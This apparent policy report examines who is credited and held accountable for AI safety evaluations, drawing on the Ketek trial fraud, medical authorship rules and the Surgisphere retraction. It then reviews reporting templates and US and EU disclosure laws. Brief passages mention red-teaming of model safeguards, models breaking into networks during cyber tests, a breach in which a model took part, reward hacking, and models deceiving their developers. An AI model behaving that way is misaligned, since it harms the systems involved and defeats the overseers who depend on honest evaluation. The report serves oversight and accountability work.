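The ethics board had also received a warning. Ann Marie Cisneros, one of PPD's monitors, told a congressional hearing that she phoned Copernicus from the site in February 2002 because she feared for the patients' safety. She said she spoke to someone she understood to be the president, who wanted to wait and see what Aventis did. The president, Sharon Hill Price, denied taking the call. Copernicus did have a memo of an anonymous call on that date, but the employee who saved it on a shared drive apparently never passed it on. Price testified that the memo turned up in an electronic search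 in 2006 but that nobody opened it until January 2008 (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Ketek Clinical Study Fraud*, 2008).

| Party | What it knew before July 2002 | What it did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirkman Campbell | Everything | Falsified records | 57 months in prison and an order to repay Aventis |
| PPD | Signs of forged consent, shared blood samples and impossible enrolment times | Told Aventis | The FDA criticised some of its follow-up, in a letter to the sponsor |
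| Copernicus | One employee had recorded an anonymous warning | Nothing | An apology to Congress in 2008 |
| Aventis | PPD's findings and those of its own auditor | Asked for explanations, ran a statistical check and submitted the data | An FDA warning letter in October 2007 |

PPD's chief executive, Fred Eshelman, relied on 21 CFR 312.52 at the hearing. PPD's contract required it to tell Aventis about investigators who broke the study plan, and it had done so. The contract did not give PPD the authority to remove an investigator or report one to the FDA, so those duties stayed with Aventis. This is a fair reading of the regulation, but it meant that PPD, which had the best evidence of fraud, could report it only to Aventis, whose drug was awaiting approval.

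Aventis's duty to tell the FDA was also limited. A sponsor that discovers a non-compliant investigator must promptly either secure compliance or end the investigator's participation, and this rule requires it to notify the FDA only if it ends the participation. Aventis kept trying to secure compliance. Paul Chew, who ran US research for Aventis's successor, Sanofi-Aventis, said that Aventis had been unable to confirm fraud and that there was no clear guideline on when to call the FDA. He also said he wished Aventis had called.

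The FDA did not accept that Aventis had done enough. Most of its corrective work consisted of memos to the file, which staff wrote after the patients had finished the study. An Aventis manager conceded that training the investigator by then had little value. The FDA also rejected the idea that hiring PPD to make the monitoring visits had transferred responsibility for them, writing that as the sponsor "Aventis retains responsibility for ensuring proper monitoring".

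The FDA inspected eight of the study's sites and considered the data from four unreliable. It disqualified another of the study's investigators, Jeffrey McLeod, whose patients had signed consent forms after the study and backdated them. One of the FDA's criminal investigators concluded that key people at Aventis had known of serious problems with Kirkman Campbell's data. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, partly because the FDA had not relied on the study when it approved Ketek, which made a fraud conviction highly unlikely. Another criminal investigator, Douglas Loveland, told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that he would have pressed for a lesser charge of making a false statement in a required report, but that offence covered only medical devices.

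The individual sanctions were also slow. In December 2007, more than four years after Kirkman Campbell's conviction, the FDA sent its *Notice of Opportunity for Hearing* (2007) to her at a federal prison camp. The notice concerned her disqualification as an investigator, and the FDA was separately seeking to ban her from providing services to drug companies. Neither sanction was in force when Congress held its hearing two months later, so she could still legally have taken part in trials.

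E6(R3) would probably not have changed much, because under it, contractors should report incidents to the sponsor, and PPD had done that. A contractor also needs permission to go to a regulator when the client does not act. Cisneros testified that PPD's lawyers had twice reminded her of her confidentiality agreement and advised her not to speak to the FDA without Aventis's approval and PPD's lawyers present. Outside evaluators of AI models often work under confidentiality terms too, and a safety report could state whether those terms allow them to take serious concerns to a regulator.

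### Authors, ghostwriters and contributor roles

Most medical journals leave it to researchers to decide who goes on a paper's author list, within rules that the journals set. The most influential rules come from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). An author must meet all four of its criteria:

- They made a substantial contribution to the design of the work, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting the data.
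- They drafted the paper or critically revised it.
- They approved the final version.
- They agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, by making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

The ICMJE added the fourth criterion in 2013. Authors should be able to identify who was responsible for each other part of the work, and should have confidence in their co-authors' integrity. They don't have to have checked everything themselves, which would be impossible in a trial with statisticians, surgeons and radiologists. Some journals also ask for a guarantor, an author who takes responsibility for the whole paper. Drummond Rennie, Veronica Yank and Linda Emanuel had proposed a similar system in *JAMA* in 1997, with a list of contributors beside the guarantors' names, because readers could no longer tell from long author lists who had done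 what.

These rules are partly a response to ghostwriting, in which someone who wrote much of a paper is not named on it. The reverse abuse is guest authorship, in which a well-known academic signs a paper after contributing little. Drug companies have combined the two. In a 2008 *JAMA* paper, Joseph Ross and colleagues studied internal documents from lawsuits over Merck's painkiller Vioxx. They found that Merck staff and medical publishing companies prepared manuscripts and then recruited academics as authors, often listing them first or second. Of 72 review articles, only half disclosed Merck's sponsorship or any payment from the company to the author.

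A reader of such an article would have thought an independent expert had weighed the evidence. Hiding the company's part in the writing caused the harm, even where the individual facts were right. A safety report misleads readers in a similar way if it calls a test "external" when the developer wrote the questions and edited the findings.

The ICMJE's criteria can also help a company hide a writer. In *PLoS Medicine* in 2011, Alastair Matheson argued that industry used them to keep its own writers off author lists, since a writer who does not approve the final version does not qualify as an author. The ICMJE now warns against disqualifying people by denying them the chance to revise or approve the paper. Similarly, outside evaluators who cannot approve a developer's account of their work should not be answerable for its wording, but readers should know that they had no say in it.

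CRediT, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, is a list of 14 roles for recording what each person did. It began with a workshop in 2012 and became a US national standard in 2022. Five roles cover the research itself: conceptualization, methodology, investigation, formal analysis and validation. Data curation, software, resources and visualization cover the materials and their presentation. Two roles are for writing, one for the original draft and one for review and editing. The last three are supervision, project administration and funding acquisition. One person can have several roles, several people can share one, and a journal can ask whether each person's contribution was lead, equal or supporting.

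CRediT labels each contributor's role, but it does not determine who qualifies as an author or who is responsible for errors. Someone can be credited with the "software" role for code that produced a wrong result and have no duty to correct the paper. The taxonomy works best when a paper also names a guarantor, who has that duty.

### The Surgisphere papers

On 22 May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, two malaria drugs that many doctors were then giving to Covid-19 patients. It reported on 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals on six continents and linked the drugs to more deaths and heart rhythm problems. Within days, the World Health Organization paused the hydroxychloroquine part of its trial.

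The data came from Surgisphere, a small American company whose founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the four authors. Outside researchers soon noticed oddities, such as more Covid-19 deaths in Australian hospitals than the whole country had officially recorded by that date. Surgisphere blamed the Australian figure on a hospital placed in the wrong category, and the journal published a correction.

The other three authors, led by the Harvard cardiologist Mandeep Mehra, then commissioned an independent review. Surgisphere refused to give the reviewers the full dataset, citing its agreements with clients. On 4 June, the three retracted the paper because they could "no longer vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources". On the same day, *The New England Journal of Medicine* retracted a paper on heart disease and Covid-19 that also used Surgisphere's data. According to that retraction notice,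 not all of the paper's authors had been able to see the raw data.

The *Lancet* paper followed the usual rules on credit. It stated that Mehra and a colleague had designed the study and that Desai had obtained and analysed the data. This seems to have been accurate, and it identified the right person to question. But Desai was the only author who could check the data, and he owned the company that sold access to it, so nobody independent had the role that CRediT calls "validation". The paper also stated that Mehra had full access to all the data, a standard declaration that gave no real assurance here. Mehra later apologised for not doing enough to ensure that the source was suitable.

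Since September 2020, the *Lancet* journals have required that more than one author directly access and verify the data, and that the paper name those authors. If a paper comes from a partnership between academics and a company, at least one of those authors must be from the academic team. The editors also promised to find reviewers with suitable expertise for papers based on large datasets.

The naming requirement is the most useful change, because an author who knows their name will appear beside "verified the data" has a reason to ask for the files. But the journal still relies on the authors' word, as it did in May 2020, and "verified" could mean anything from opening a spreadsheet to tracing a sample of patients back to hospital records. A safety report could likewise name someone outside the developer who had seen the transcripts behind a headline result, and state what they checked.

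### Why an AI tool cannot be an author

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few researchers listed it as a co-author. Journals and their advisers quickly objected. In February 2023, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, issued a position statement against the practice for two main reasons. An AI tool cannot take responsibility for the work, and because it is not a legal entity, it cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements.

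In May 2023 the ICMJE added its own rule that chatbots should not be listed as authors, because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. Neither body's reasoning depends on how good the tool's work is. A model that wrote most of a paper and found its main result would have done more than enough to meet the first criterion if it were human. It would still fail the fourth, because it cannot be held accountable when a reader finds a mistake two years later.

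Human authors can also fail the fourth criterion, as Mehra did when he could not check Surgisphere's data. But he could commission a review, retract the paper and apologise, and his reputation suffered, whereas no AI tool has a comparable stake in the outcome.

COPE and the ICMJE ask authors to disclose their use of AI tools instead of listing the tools as authors. COPE asks them to state in the methods section, or a similar one, which tool they used and how. The ICMJE asks them to describe that use in both the cover letter and the paper. Help with writing goes in the acknowledgements, and help with data collection, analysis or figures goes in the methods. The human authors remain responsible for everything the tool produced.

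This is a sensible minimum for a paper that an AI model helped to edit, but it is not enough when the results depend on the model's judgements. The 2023 texts do not call for reporting the prompt or the model's error rate.

### Do researchers comply?

Researchers broke the authorship rules long before chatbots. Joseph Wislar and colleagues surveyed corresponding authors about articles published in six leading medical journals in 2008. Respondents reported a guest author, a ghost author or both on 21% of the articles, down from 29% in 1996. Ghost authorship fell from 11.5% to 7.9%, but guest authorship barely changed. The true figures were probably higher, since people may hesitate to admit breaking the rules.

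Contribution statements are not very reliable. Vesna Ilakovac and colleagues (2007) asked corresponding authors at one journal to describe their own contributions twice. More than two-thirds gave a different answer about at least one contribution the second time. Few had an obvious reason to lie, and people easily forget who did what by the time a paper is ready. A developer would avoid much of this problem by recording who did each step of a safety test as it happens.

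Promises to share data have a worse record. In a 2022 study, Mirko Gabelica, Ružica Bojčić and Livia Puljak asked for the data behind 1,792 papers whose authors had offered to share it on request. They received it for only 122 (6.8%).

Disclosure of AI use also seems to fall well short of actual use. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues (2025) used words that became suddenly common after ChatGPT appeared to estimate that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024. When 49 journals from the BMJ's publisher asked authors about AI at submission that year, 5.7% reported using it. The figures cover different papers, so the comparison is rough, but the first is a minimum and the second came from a direct question.

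Published papers rarely disclose AI use. In a 2025 preprint, Yongyuan He and Yi Bu searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed it, about one in a thousand. Some other authors may have disclosed it only to the editor, in a form or cover letter. He and Bu also found that AI-assisted writing had grown about as fast in journals with a policy on AI as in journals without one.

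Authors have a reason not to disclose that they used AI. In 13 experiments, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) found that people trusted someone less after learning that they had used AI for a task. Editors also cannot easily prove that an author used a chatbot to polish a paragraph. AI developers can comply with disclosure rules more easily because automated graders leave logs. The developer can use the logs to establish which model scored which transcripts, and an outside reviewer with access to them can check the claim.

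## What AI reporting templates ask about who did the work

Since 2025, researchers, government bodies and OpenAI have published templates and guides for AI safety reports. They go into some detail on how a test worked, but much less on who carried out each step. Following them is voluntary. A medical journal can refuse a paper whose authors don't state what each of them did, but no editor has that power over an AI developer's system card.

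### STREAM

STREAM is a standard for reporting benchmark results on chemical and biological risks. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out its 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum for a criterion and a full point for meeting it in full. Four of the eight authors work at METR or SecureBio, which themselves test AI models.

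Seven of the criteria cover the answer key and the grading:

| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key or rubric | Qualifications and affiliation of the people who wrote it | Any quality checks |
| Human graders | Qualifications and affiliation | Number of graders and how the evaluator recruited them |
| Human grading process | Instructions, and whether graders knew whose answers they were marking | Graders per answer, and how they settled disagreements |
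| Agreement between human graders | Whether it was high | A statistic |
| AI grader | The base model | Any changes to that model |
| AI grading process | Rubric and instructions | An example prompt, and how the evaluator combined repeated gradings |
| Check on the AI grader | Whether anyone compared it with people or another AI grader, and who the people were | The level of agreement, and how much of the test the check covered |

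A report can leave out anything that would identify an individual grader. For example, a reader would learn that five microbiologists with PhDs from a particular firm's expert network marked the answers, but not the microbiologists' names. Form AP takes a similar approach to accounting firms' staff.

The last criterion in the table is weaker than it looks because a developer that never checked its AI grader can get full credit by briefly explaining why. McCaslin and colleagues intended the standard to measure how well a company reports its tests, and they warn against using it to judge whether a model is safe. But full credit for an explanation such as "we did not have time" could easily mislead someone who looks only at the total. The suggested statistics, such as a correlation between human and AI grades, also don't give the separate rates of missed cases and false alarms that a reader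 needs to correct a result.

STREAM has two useful rules for tests that a developer and an outsider both worked on. If they created a benchmark together, the developer must state its role. If the developer changed the scoring or method of an outsider's test, it must disclose and justify the change. A rule like the first might have revealed OpenAI's part in FrontierMath if it had applied to mathematics benchmarks, though OpenAI could have argued that commissioning and owning the problems was not the same as creating them.

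The other criteria are mostly about methods. A report must describe the threat model but need not state who chose it. It should mention notable disagreements over what the results mean, a requirement that would probably have covered the internal critique of Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic left out of its card. It should also state how much time was available to interpret the results before release. Neither item requires the report to identify who interpreted them. McCaslin and colleagues sensibly advise companies to have outside evaluators fill in the parts of the template they know best, but the checklist has no item for marking those parts.

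STREAM also covers only benchmarks, not red-teaming or trials with human participants, so it would not settle how much Anthropic should disclose about the "multiple expert graders" in its biology trial. The information has to be in the developer's own report, so SecureBio's separate account of testing GPT-6.2 Astra would earn OpenAI's card no points unless OpenAI repeated the details in the card.

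### Outside statements in place of sensitive details

Some details of a biology test could help an attacker, and others are trade secrets. A developer can leave out such details without losing points if it gives them to an independent party, such as AISI, and says so in its report. That party then provides a statement about the missing information for the developer to include.

Suppose a rubric lists the laboratory steps that count as dangerous help. The developer could publish a redacted version, send the full rubric to AISI, and print AISI's statement beside the score. Readers would learn very little from "AISI has received the rubric", and much more from a statement that AISI's biologists had applied the rubric to 50 answers and agreed with the grader on 46. The *Lancet* journals' rule that named authors must have "verified" the data is similarly vague about what was checked.

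This arrangement depends on the developer having the details. Anthropic doesn't have those details for the US National Nuclear Security Administration's tests, so only the agency could vouch for how it graded them.

### Three model reports scored against STREAM

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM, a standard all three had helped write, to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published these reports in spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and the researchers chose them because they were among the most detailed available.

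Of the 23 criteria in the study's count, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, eight of them fully, and seven were met by none. Individual tests met fewer. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23 applicable criteria at least partly, and Google DeepMind's met five of 19. Within a single OpenAI document, one test met 11 of 20 and another met eight of 22.

Reed and colleagues scored the grader criteria but drew no separate conclusion about them. The gaps they discuss are missing example questions, incomplete accounts of how testers drew out the models' abilities, and no statement of what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. They suggest that companies may have withheld some of this information for security or commercial reasons, and recommend redacted examples and outside statements.

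One of their examples does bear on who did what. All three companies used versions of SecureBio's virology test. OpenAI's version asked models to pick a single correct answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both with its recommended format, which requires finding every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. A reader of the o3 report would have concluded that the new model was no better at virology, but the equal scores were probably due to the easier format. The report did state the format, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, so OpenAI was not hiding anything. But crediting SecureBio with the test would not have told readers that OpenAI chose how to run it.

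The study is small, and the three researchers accept that others could reasonably score the same reports differently. Two of them scored most of the tests separately, then all three settled disagreements together. They also sent the results to the companies for comment. They thought reporting was becoming more detailed over time, so the scores may be a poor guide to cards from late 2026.

### Audit Cards

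STREAM starts from the test, whereas Audit Cards start from the people who ran it. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, proposed that anyone reporting a formal evaluation of an AI system, which they call an audit, should cover six features:

- who the auditors are, including their expertise, track record and possible biases
- what they evaluated and why, and what would make the result out of date
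- how they did it
- what access to the model they had, and how much time, money and computing power
- the integrity of the process, meaning how someone chose the auditors, who paid them and what conflicts of interest they had
- who reviewed the work, and how a reader can ask for a correction

For each of these, the auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. They can put this information in a system card instead of a separate document.

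The fourth and fifth features would have helped with several of the cases above. They would have required Epoch AI to disclose who funded FrontierMath, and made the three days AISI had with Opus 4.6 a standard entry instead of a detail that a careful evaluator chose to mention.

Staufer and colleagues then scored how much detail 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 gave, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for what the auditors had evaluated, 1.15 for how, 0.75 for who the auditors were, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for integrity. Twelve reports gave some detail of the auditors' expertise, but only three gave their background.

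Only three of the 20 reports disclosed anything about selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and all three came from model developers. Even these tended to describe the contracts of people hired to provide a human comparison, not those of the evaluation team. Seven reports came from outside evaluators (METR, Apollo Research and government institutes), and all seven scored zero for integrity. The scores measure only disclosure, so they don't show that the work was biased. But outside evaluators present their independence as a reason to trust them, so they should be the first to explain who pays them and who chose them.

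Staufer and colleagues also interviewed 10 people who work on evaluations. Some said that clients judge evaluators mainly by reputation and impressions of their earlier work. One, who writes such reports, said that evaluators leave out how they chose and trained their staff because they lack time or think the technical details are enough to show quality. Technical details were not enough in the case of SWE-bench Verified, where faulty tests went unnoticed for 18 months even though OpenAI had published its method in unusual detail.

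The "who" feature treats the auditors as one team, so a card listing the qualifications of Anthropic's and Irregular's staff would not have shown who was responsible for making sure that the prompt matched the network.

### Evaluation Cards

Evaluators have historically been slow to adopt documentation they have to fill in by hand. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents software that collects results others have published, along with benchmark descriptions, and displays them in one format. The software covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

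For each result, one field records whether the evaluator was the model's developer, a third party or a collaboration between them. This is the simplest form of attribution in any of the templates, and it allows comparisons between evaluators. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same metric, their figures differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different test settings could explain many of these differences, but readers often can't check, because 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where both a developer and an outsider had reported, the developers had supplied none of these settings and the outsiders had supplied 16.6% of them.

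However, the field describes the whole result, so a reader who sees "collaboration" can't tell whether the outsider wrote the questions, ran the model or only checked the final figure. A score that Epoch AI produced on FrontierMath would presumably count as third-party, even though OpenAI commissioned the problems. The benchmark descriptions that Ghosh and colleagues import may fill in some of this history, but only if the benchmark's creators published it.

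### Guidance from governments

In a post on ISED's website, the Canadian AI Safety Institute gives the most direct government advice on the subject. It says evaluators should disclose their relationship with the developer so that readers can judge possible bias and decide whether they need further independent tests. It asks evaluators to report the version of any AI grader, but not the number or qualifications of human graders. It also says that evaluators who withhold a dangerous dataset should still explain how it was created and validated.

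The post distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough to understand the results, trusted bodies such as governments can see more sensitive material, and developers may need full details of any weaknesses to fix them. Attribution could work the same way, with a developer naming a contractor publicly but giving the names of the contractor's biologists only to a regulator.

The US guidance is a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST. The Center published it in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It is for technical staff at companies and outside evaluators, and one of its three sections covers analysing and reporting results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the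 reporting practices, which include giving results for individual questions as well as averages, releasing transcripts, and qualifying any claims.

The Princeton researchers wanted stronger language on transcripts. They had used an AI model to search the transcripts of a customer-service test for broken rules, and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. The final scores did not show this. With transcripts, an outsider can regrade the answers instead of trusting the original grader. Regrading is better than attribution where it is possible, but developers can't publish transcripts full of advice on pathogens.

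NIST and its counterparts elsewhere also contributed to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for third-party evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It recommends deciding explicitly whether to automate grading, and checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It also recommends that evaluators who adjust a prompt or rubric between runs record what they changed, why, and what effect it had. This record would be more useful if it also named the person or company that asked for the change. The guide does not cover interpreting results, red-teaming, testing agents or trials with people, although it notes that many of its practices also suit agents.

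### OpenAI's playbook

OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluations, published in May 2026, lists six things a report should include: the claim the test supports, the content of the test, the system tested, the budget, the methods for drawing out the model's ability, and the checks on whether the result is valid. No item covers who carried out any step. The last item comes closest, since it calls for an explanation of how the assessors looked for problems such as reward hacking, but not of who they were.

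The six items are useful. In AISI's cyber tests, for example, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, so a score is hard to interpret unless the budget is reported. OpenAI may also have thought attribution unnecessary, since the list is for outside evaluators, whose names are already on their reports.

An evaluator's name on the cover of a report doesn't show what the developer contributed. OpenAI advises evaluators on how to draw out a model's full ability, and asks those testing capabilities to run at least one baseline through Codex, its coding agent. When AISI tested the safeguards on GPT-5.5, OpenAI supplied the malicious requests, and AISI's red team devised the attack and used Codex to build software for it. OpenAI explains this division of work in the playbook, but an evaluator could follow the six-item list and still leave it out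 of a report.

### The steps that no template covers

The table shows whether each template requires people to state who did a step, not just how they did it. Audit Cards describe the evaluators as one team, so the table lists them under running the model. The table leaves out NIST's draft and the International Network's guide, which deal mainly with methods.

| Step | STREAM | Audit Cards | Evaluation Cards | ISED | OpenAI's list |
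|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | No | No | No | No | No |
| Test items | Yes, for the answer key or rubric | No | Partly, through benchmark descriptions | No | No |
| Environment | No | No | No | No | No |
| Running the model | No | Yes, as one team | Yes, as developer, third party or both | Only the evaluator's ties to the developer | No |
| Grading | Yes, for people and AI models | No | No | Yes for AI models, no for people | No |
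| Transcript review | No | No | No | No | No |
| Interpretation | No | No | No | No | No |
| Release decision | No | No | No | No | No |

Some of the omissions are deliberate. McCaslin and colleagues limited STREAM to benchmarks partly because they lacked the capacity to cover more, and they did not want to give safety teams much more work than a rigorous test already requires. They also removed items that experts considered too sensitive and items of unclear value to outside reviewers. Staufer and colleagues worry about the burden on small evaluators and about auditors' privacy, and suggest reporting auditors' backgrounds anonymously or in combined form. ISED warns that rigid templates could encourage evaluators to game them.

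These are good reasons to keep a template short and to protect individuals, but not to leave out which organisation built the environment or which officer approved the release. Each fact would take one line, and Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 already identifies the officers by job title.

Ghosh and colleagues give a more specific reason. They reviewed 52 papers and extracted 730 recommendations, but their software includes only items likely to appear in published documents. They left decisions made before or during a test, such as a pilot run or a fix halfway through, to other records such as preregistration, in which researchers file their plans in advance. They feared that asking for unpublished information would put evaluators off, as earlier forms had. That makes sense for a tool that collects public data. But if every template made the same choice, none would prompt developers to publish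 who fixed the test software halfway through, and the next template's designers would again find no published record of it.

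## What AI laws require reports to say about outside evaluators

Reporting templates are voluntary, but developers risk fines if they break reporting laws. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make the largest AI developers publish safety reports, and developers in the European Union report to a regulator. The state laws cover outside evaluators mostly in a single phrase.

### California's clause on third-party evaluators

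California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish a transparency report whenever they release a new or substantially modified model. If the company and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, the report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is broadly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The summary must include "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" (Public.law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). Developers can put all of this in a system card.

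SB 53 does not define "third-party evaluator". The term could cover AISI, which designs its own tests, or a contractor that builds an environment to a developer's specifications. The law does not require developers to disclose evaluators' names, methods or contract terms.

The summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 has one sentence on unnamed "external testing". A developer that published only this sentence about its evaluators could argue that it had complied with SB 53. The state's attorney general could reply that "extent" means how much outside evaluators were involved, and that the sentence shows only that there was some involvement. The attorney general would have the better argument, but "two outside firms tested the model for a week" might satisfy even that reading. SB 53 does not require developers to give fuller details, even those that would fit in one sentence, such as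 that SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks before release, chose its own methods and published its own report.

The developer alone is responsible for the report. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), available in full in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, bars developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The law exempts statements that are both reasonable and made in good faith, so a false statement that is honest but careless can still break it.

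Suppose a contractor mistakenly tells a developer that a model had no internet access during its cyber tests, and the developer repeats this in its system card. Before July 2026, it may have been reasonable to take the contractor's word. After the Irregular incidents, doing so would be harder to defend if the developer had not tested the connection itself. In either case, California could not use SB 53 to fine the contractor.

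The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. Only the attorney general can sue. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller developers of frontier models, but the fines apply only to large ones.

SB 53 also does little about mistakes found after a release. A developer must publish its report by the time it releases the model, but has no explicit duty to amend the report if a test later turns out to be faulty. US auditors, by contrast, must file an amended Form AP if the original was wrong. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but these involve death, injury, catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The break-ins during Irregular's tests don't seem to qualify, based on the published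 accounts.

According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), California's expert working group on AI called third-party risk assessments "essential" and recommended legal "safe harbors" for the people who carry them out, like those for cybersecurity testers. SB 53 contains no safe harbor. Its whistleblower rules protect employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, but probably not the staff of an outside firm. The law would be little help to someone in the position of Ann Marie Cisneros, who monitored Ketek's investigators for a contractor.

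A 2025 draft of SB 53 would also have required annual third-party audits, but the final law left them out. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the requirement would not have started until 2030, to give "the nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without outside verification the state might enforce the law only in egregious cases. This is a fair concern for statements about evaluators, because if a developer exaggerated an outside firm's role, the people most likely to notice would be the firm's own staff, who may have signed a confidentiality agreement.

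### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) has the same phrase about third-party evaluators, the same revenue threshold and the same exception for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

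Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and transparency reports that California and New York require as identical. But the wording differs slightly for frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they manage catastrophic risk. California requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer "approaches" the use of third parties, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" that use. A developer that wrote only that it uses outside evaluators where appropriate would have a weaker defence in New York.

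New York is also creating an office to administer the law, and the office may consider further reporting requirements. It could use this power to define "extent", or to ask for evaluators' names, without a new statute.

The RAISE Act leaves developers free to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident. A developer could blame a testing firm, as Meta blamed Irregular. But this provision concerns only harm, so it would not excuse a developer for publishing a misleading report. The developer also does not have to disclose beforehand which work it expects another firm to answer for, whereas a US auditor must do so when it divides responsibility.

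Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, made Illinois the third state with such duties and the first to require independent audits. The Illinois General Assembly's text of the act repeats the phrase about evaluators and also requires developers to provide the summaries in a machine-readable format, to help others verify their claims. The fines are the same as New York's.

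From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the law's rules on frameworks and reports. The auditor must have proven competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law, but the developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises.

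The auditor must judge whether the developer complied, not whether its model is safe. Compliance includes describing evaluators' involvement and not making misleading statements, so an auditor could compare a phrase like "external testing" with the contract and the evaluator's own report. The auditor must also assess internal controls, including which senior staff are responsible for the work of employees and contractors. In a case like the Irregular tests, the auditor could find that nobody was responsible for checking that the prompt matched the network.

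In Illinois, the audit report must list the personnel involved, any conflicts of interest, the method and the kinds of information reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions. Illinois requires much more detailed attribution from auditors than from developers, who can summarise months of biology testing in a sentence.

The independence rules bar an audit firm from owning shares in the developer, but the developer still chooses and pays the firm, and could be its only customer. Under the act, a developer that skips the audit can be fined, but an auditor who signs a false report cannot, so a victim or prosecutor would have to use other laws against the auditor.

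### Rules for the evaluators themselves

California turned to regulating evaluators in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more bills. SB 813 covers "independent verification organizations", which assess AI systems and models. According to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, the scheme is voluntary, and the organisations will have to show expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess. The state must certify them by 1 January 2028, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. CIO Dive reports that the other bill, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

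The California and Illinois schemes could work well together. Illinois requires a competent auditor from the same day in 2028 but has no list of approved firms, so a firm could use a California certificate as some evidence of its competence.

California's officials will have to decide what independence means for firms that depend on developers for access and computing power. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach is a good test case. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, and that the model it used for the analysis came from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. A ban on accepting anything from the company under review would have ruled METR out, and few non-profits could pay such a bill themselves. The choice of model seems the more serious problem, because a related model may share the attacker's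 blind spots, while OpenAI gained little control over METR's conclusions by providing the credits. A rule that covered only money would not address the choice of model.

### The EU Code and the White House accord

The European Union asks for much more detail, but companies mostly provide it privately. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains that these companies can demonstrate compliance by signing the EU's Code of Practice. Most leading American developers signed the code's safety and security chapter in 2025, but Meta refused.

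Signatories send a safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this with California, where the reports are public. Signatories publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

Under the chapter, the developer's own evaluation team must be qualified, for example through a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field, and must have enough time and computing power. Qualified independent evaluators must also test the model unless it is similar in safety to one the developer has already assessed, or the developer searched early and could not find anyone suitable. The model report must include any available reports from these evaluators and explain why the developer chose them. If there were no independent evaluators,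 it must justify their absence. It must also describe the access and resources that internal and outside evaluators received.

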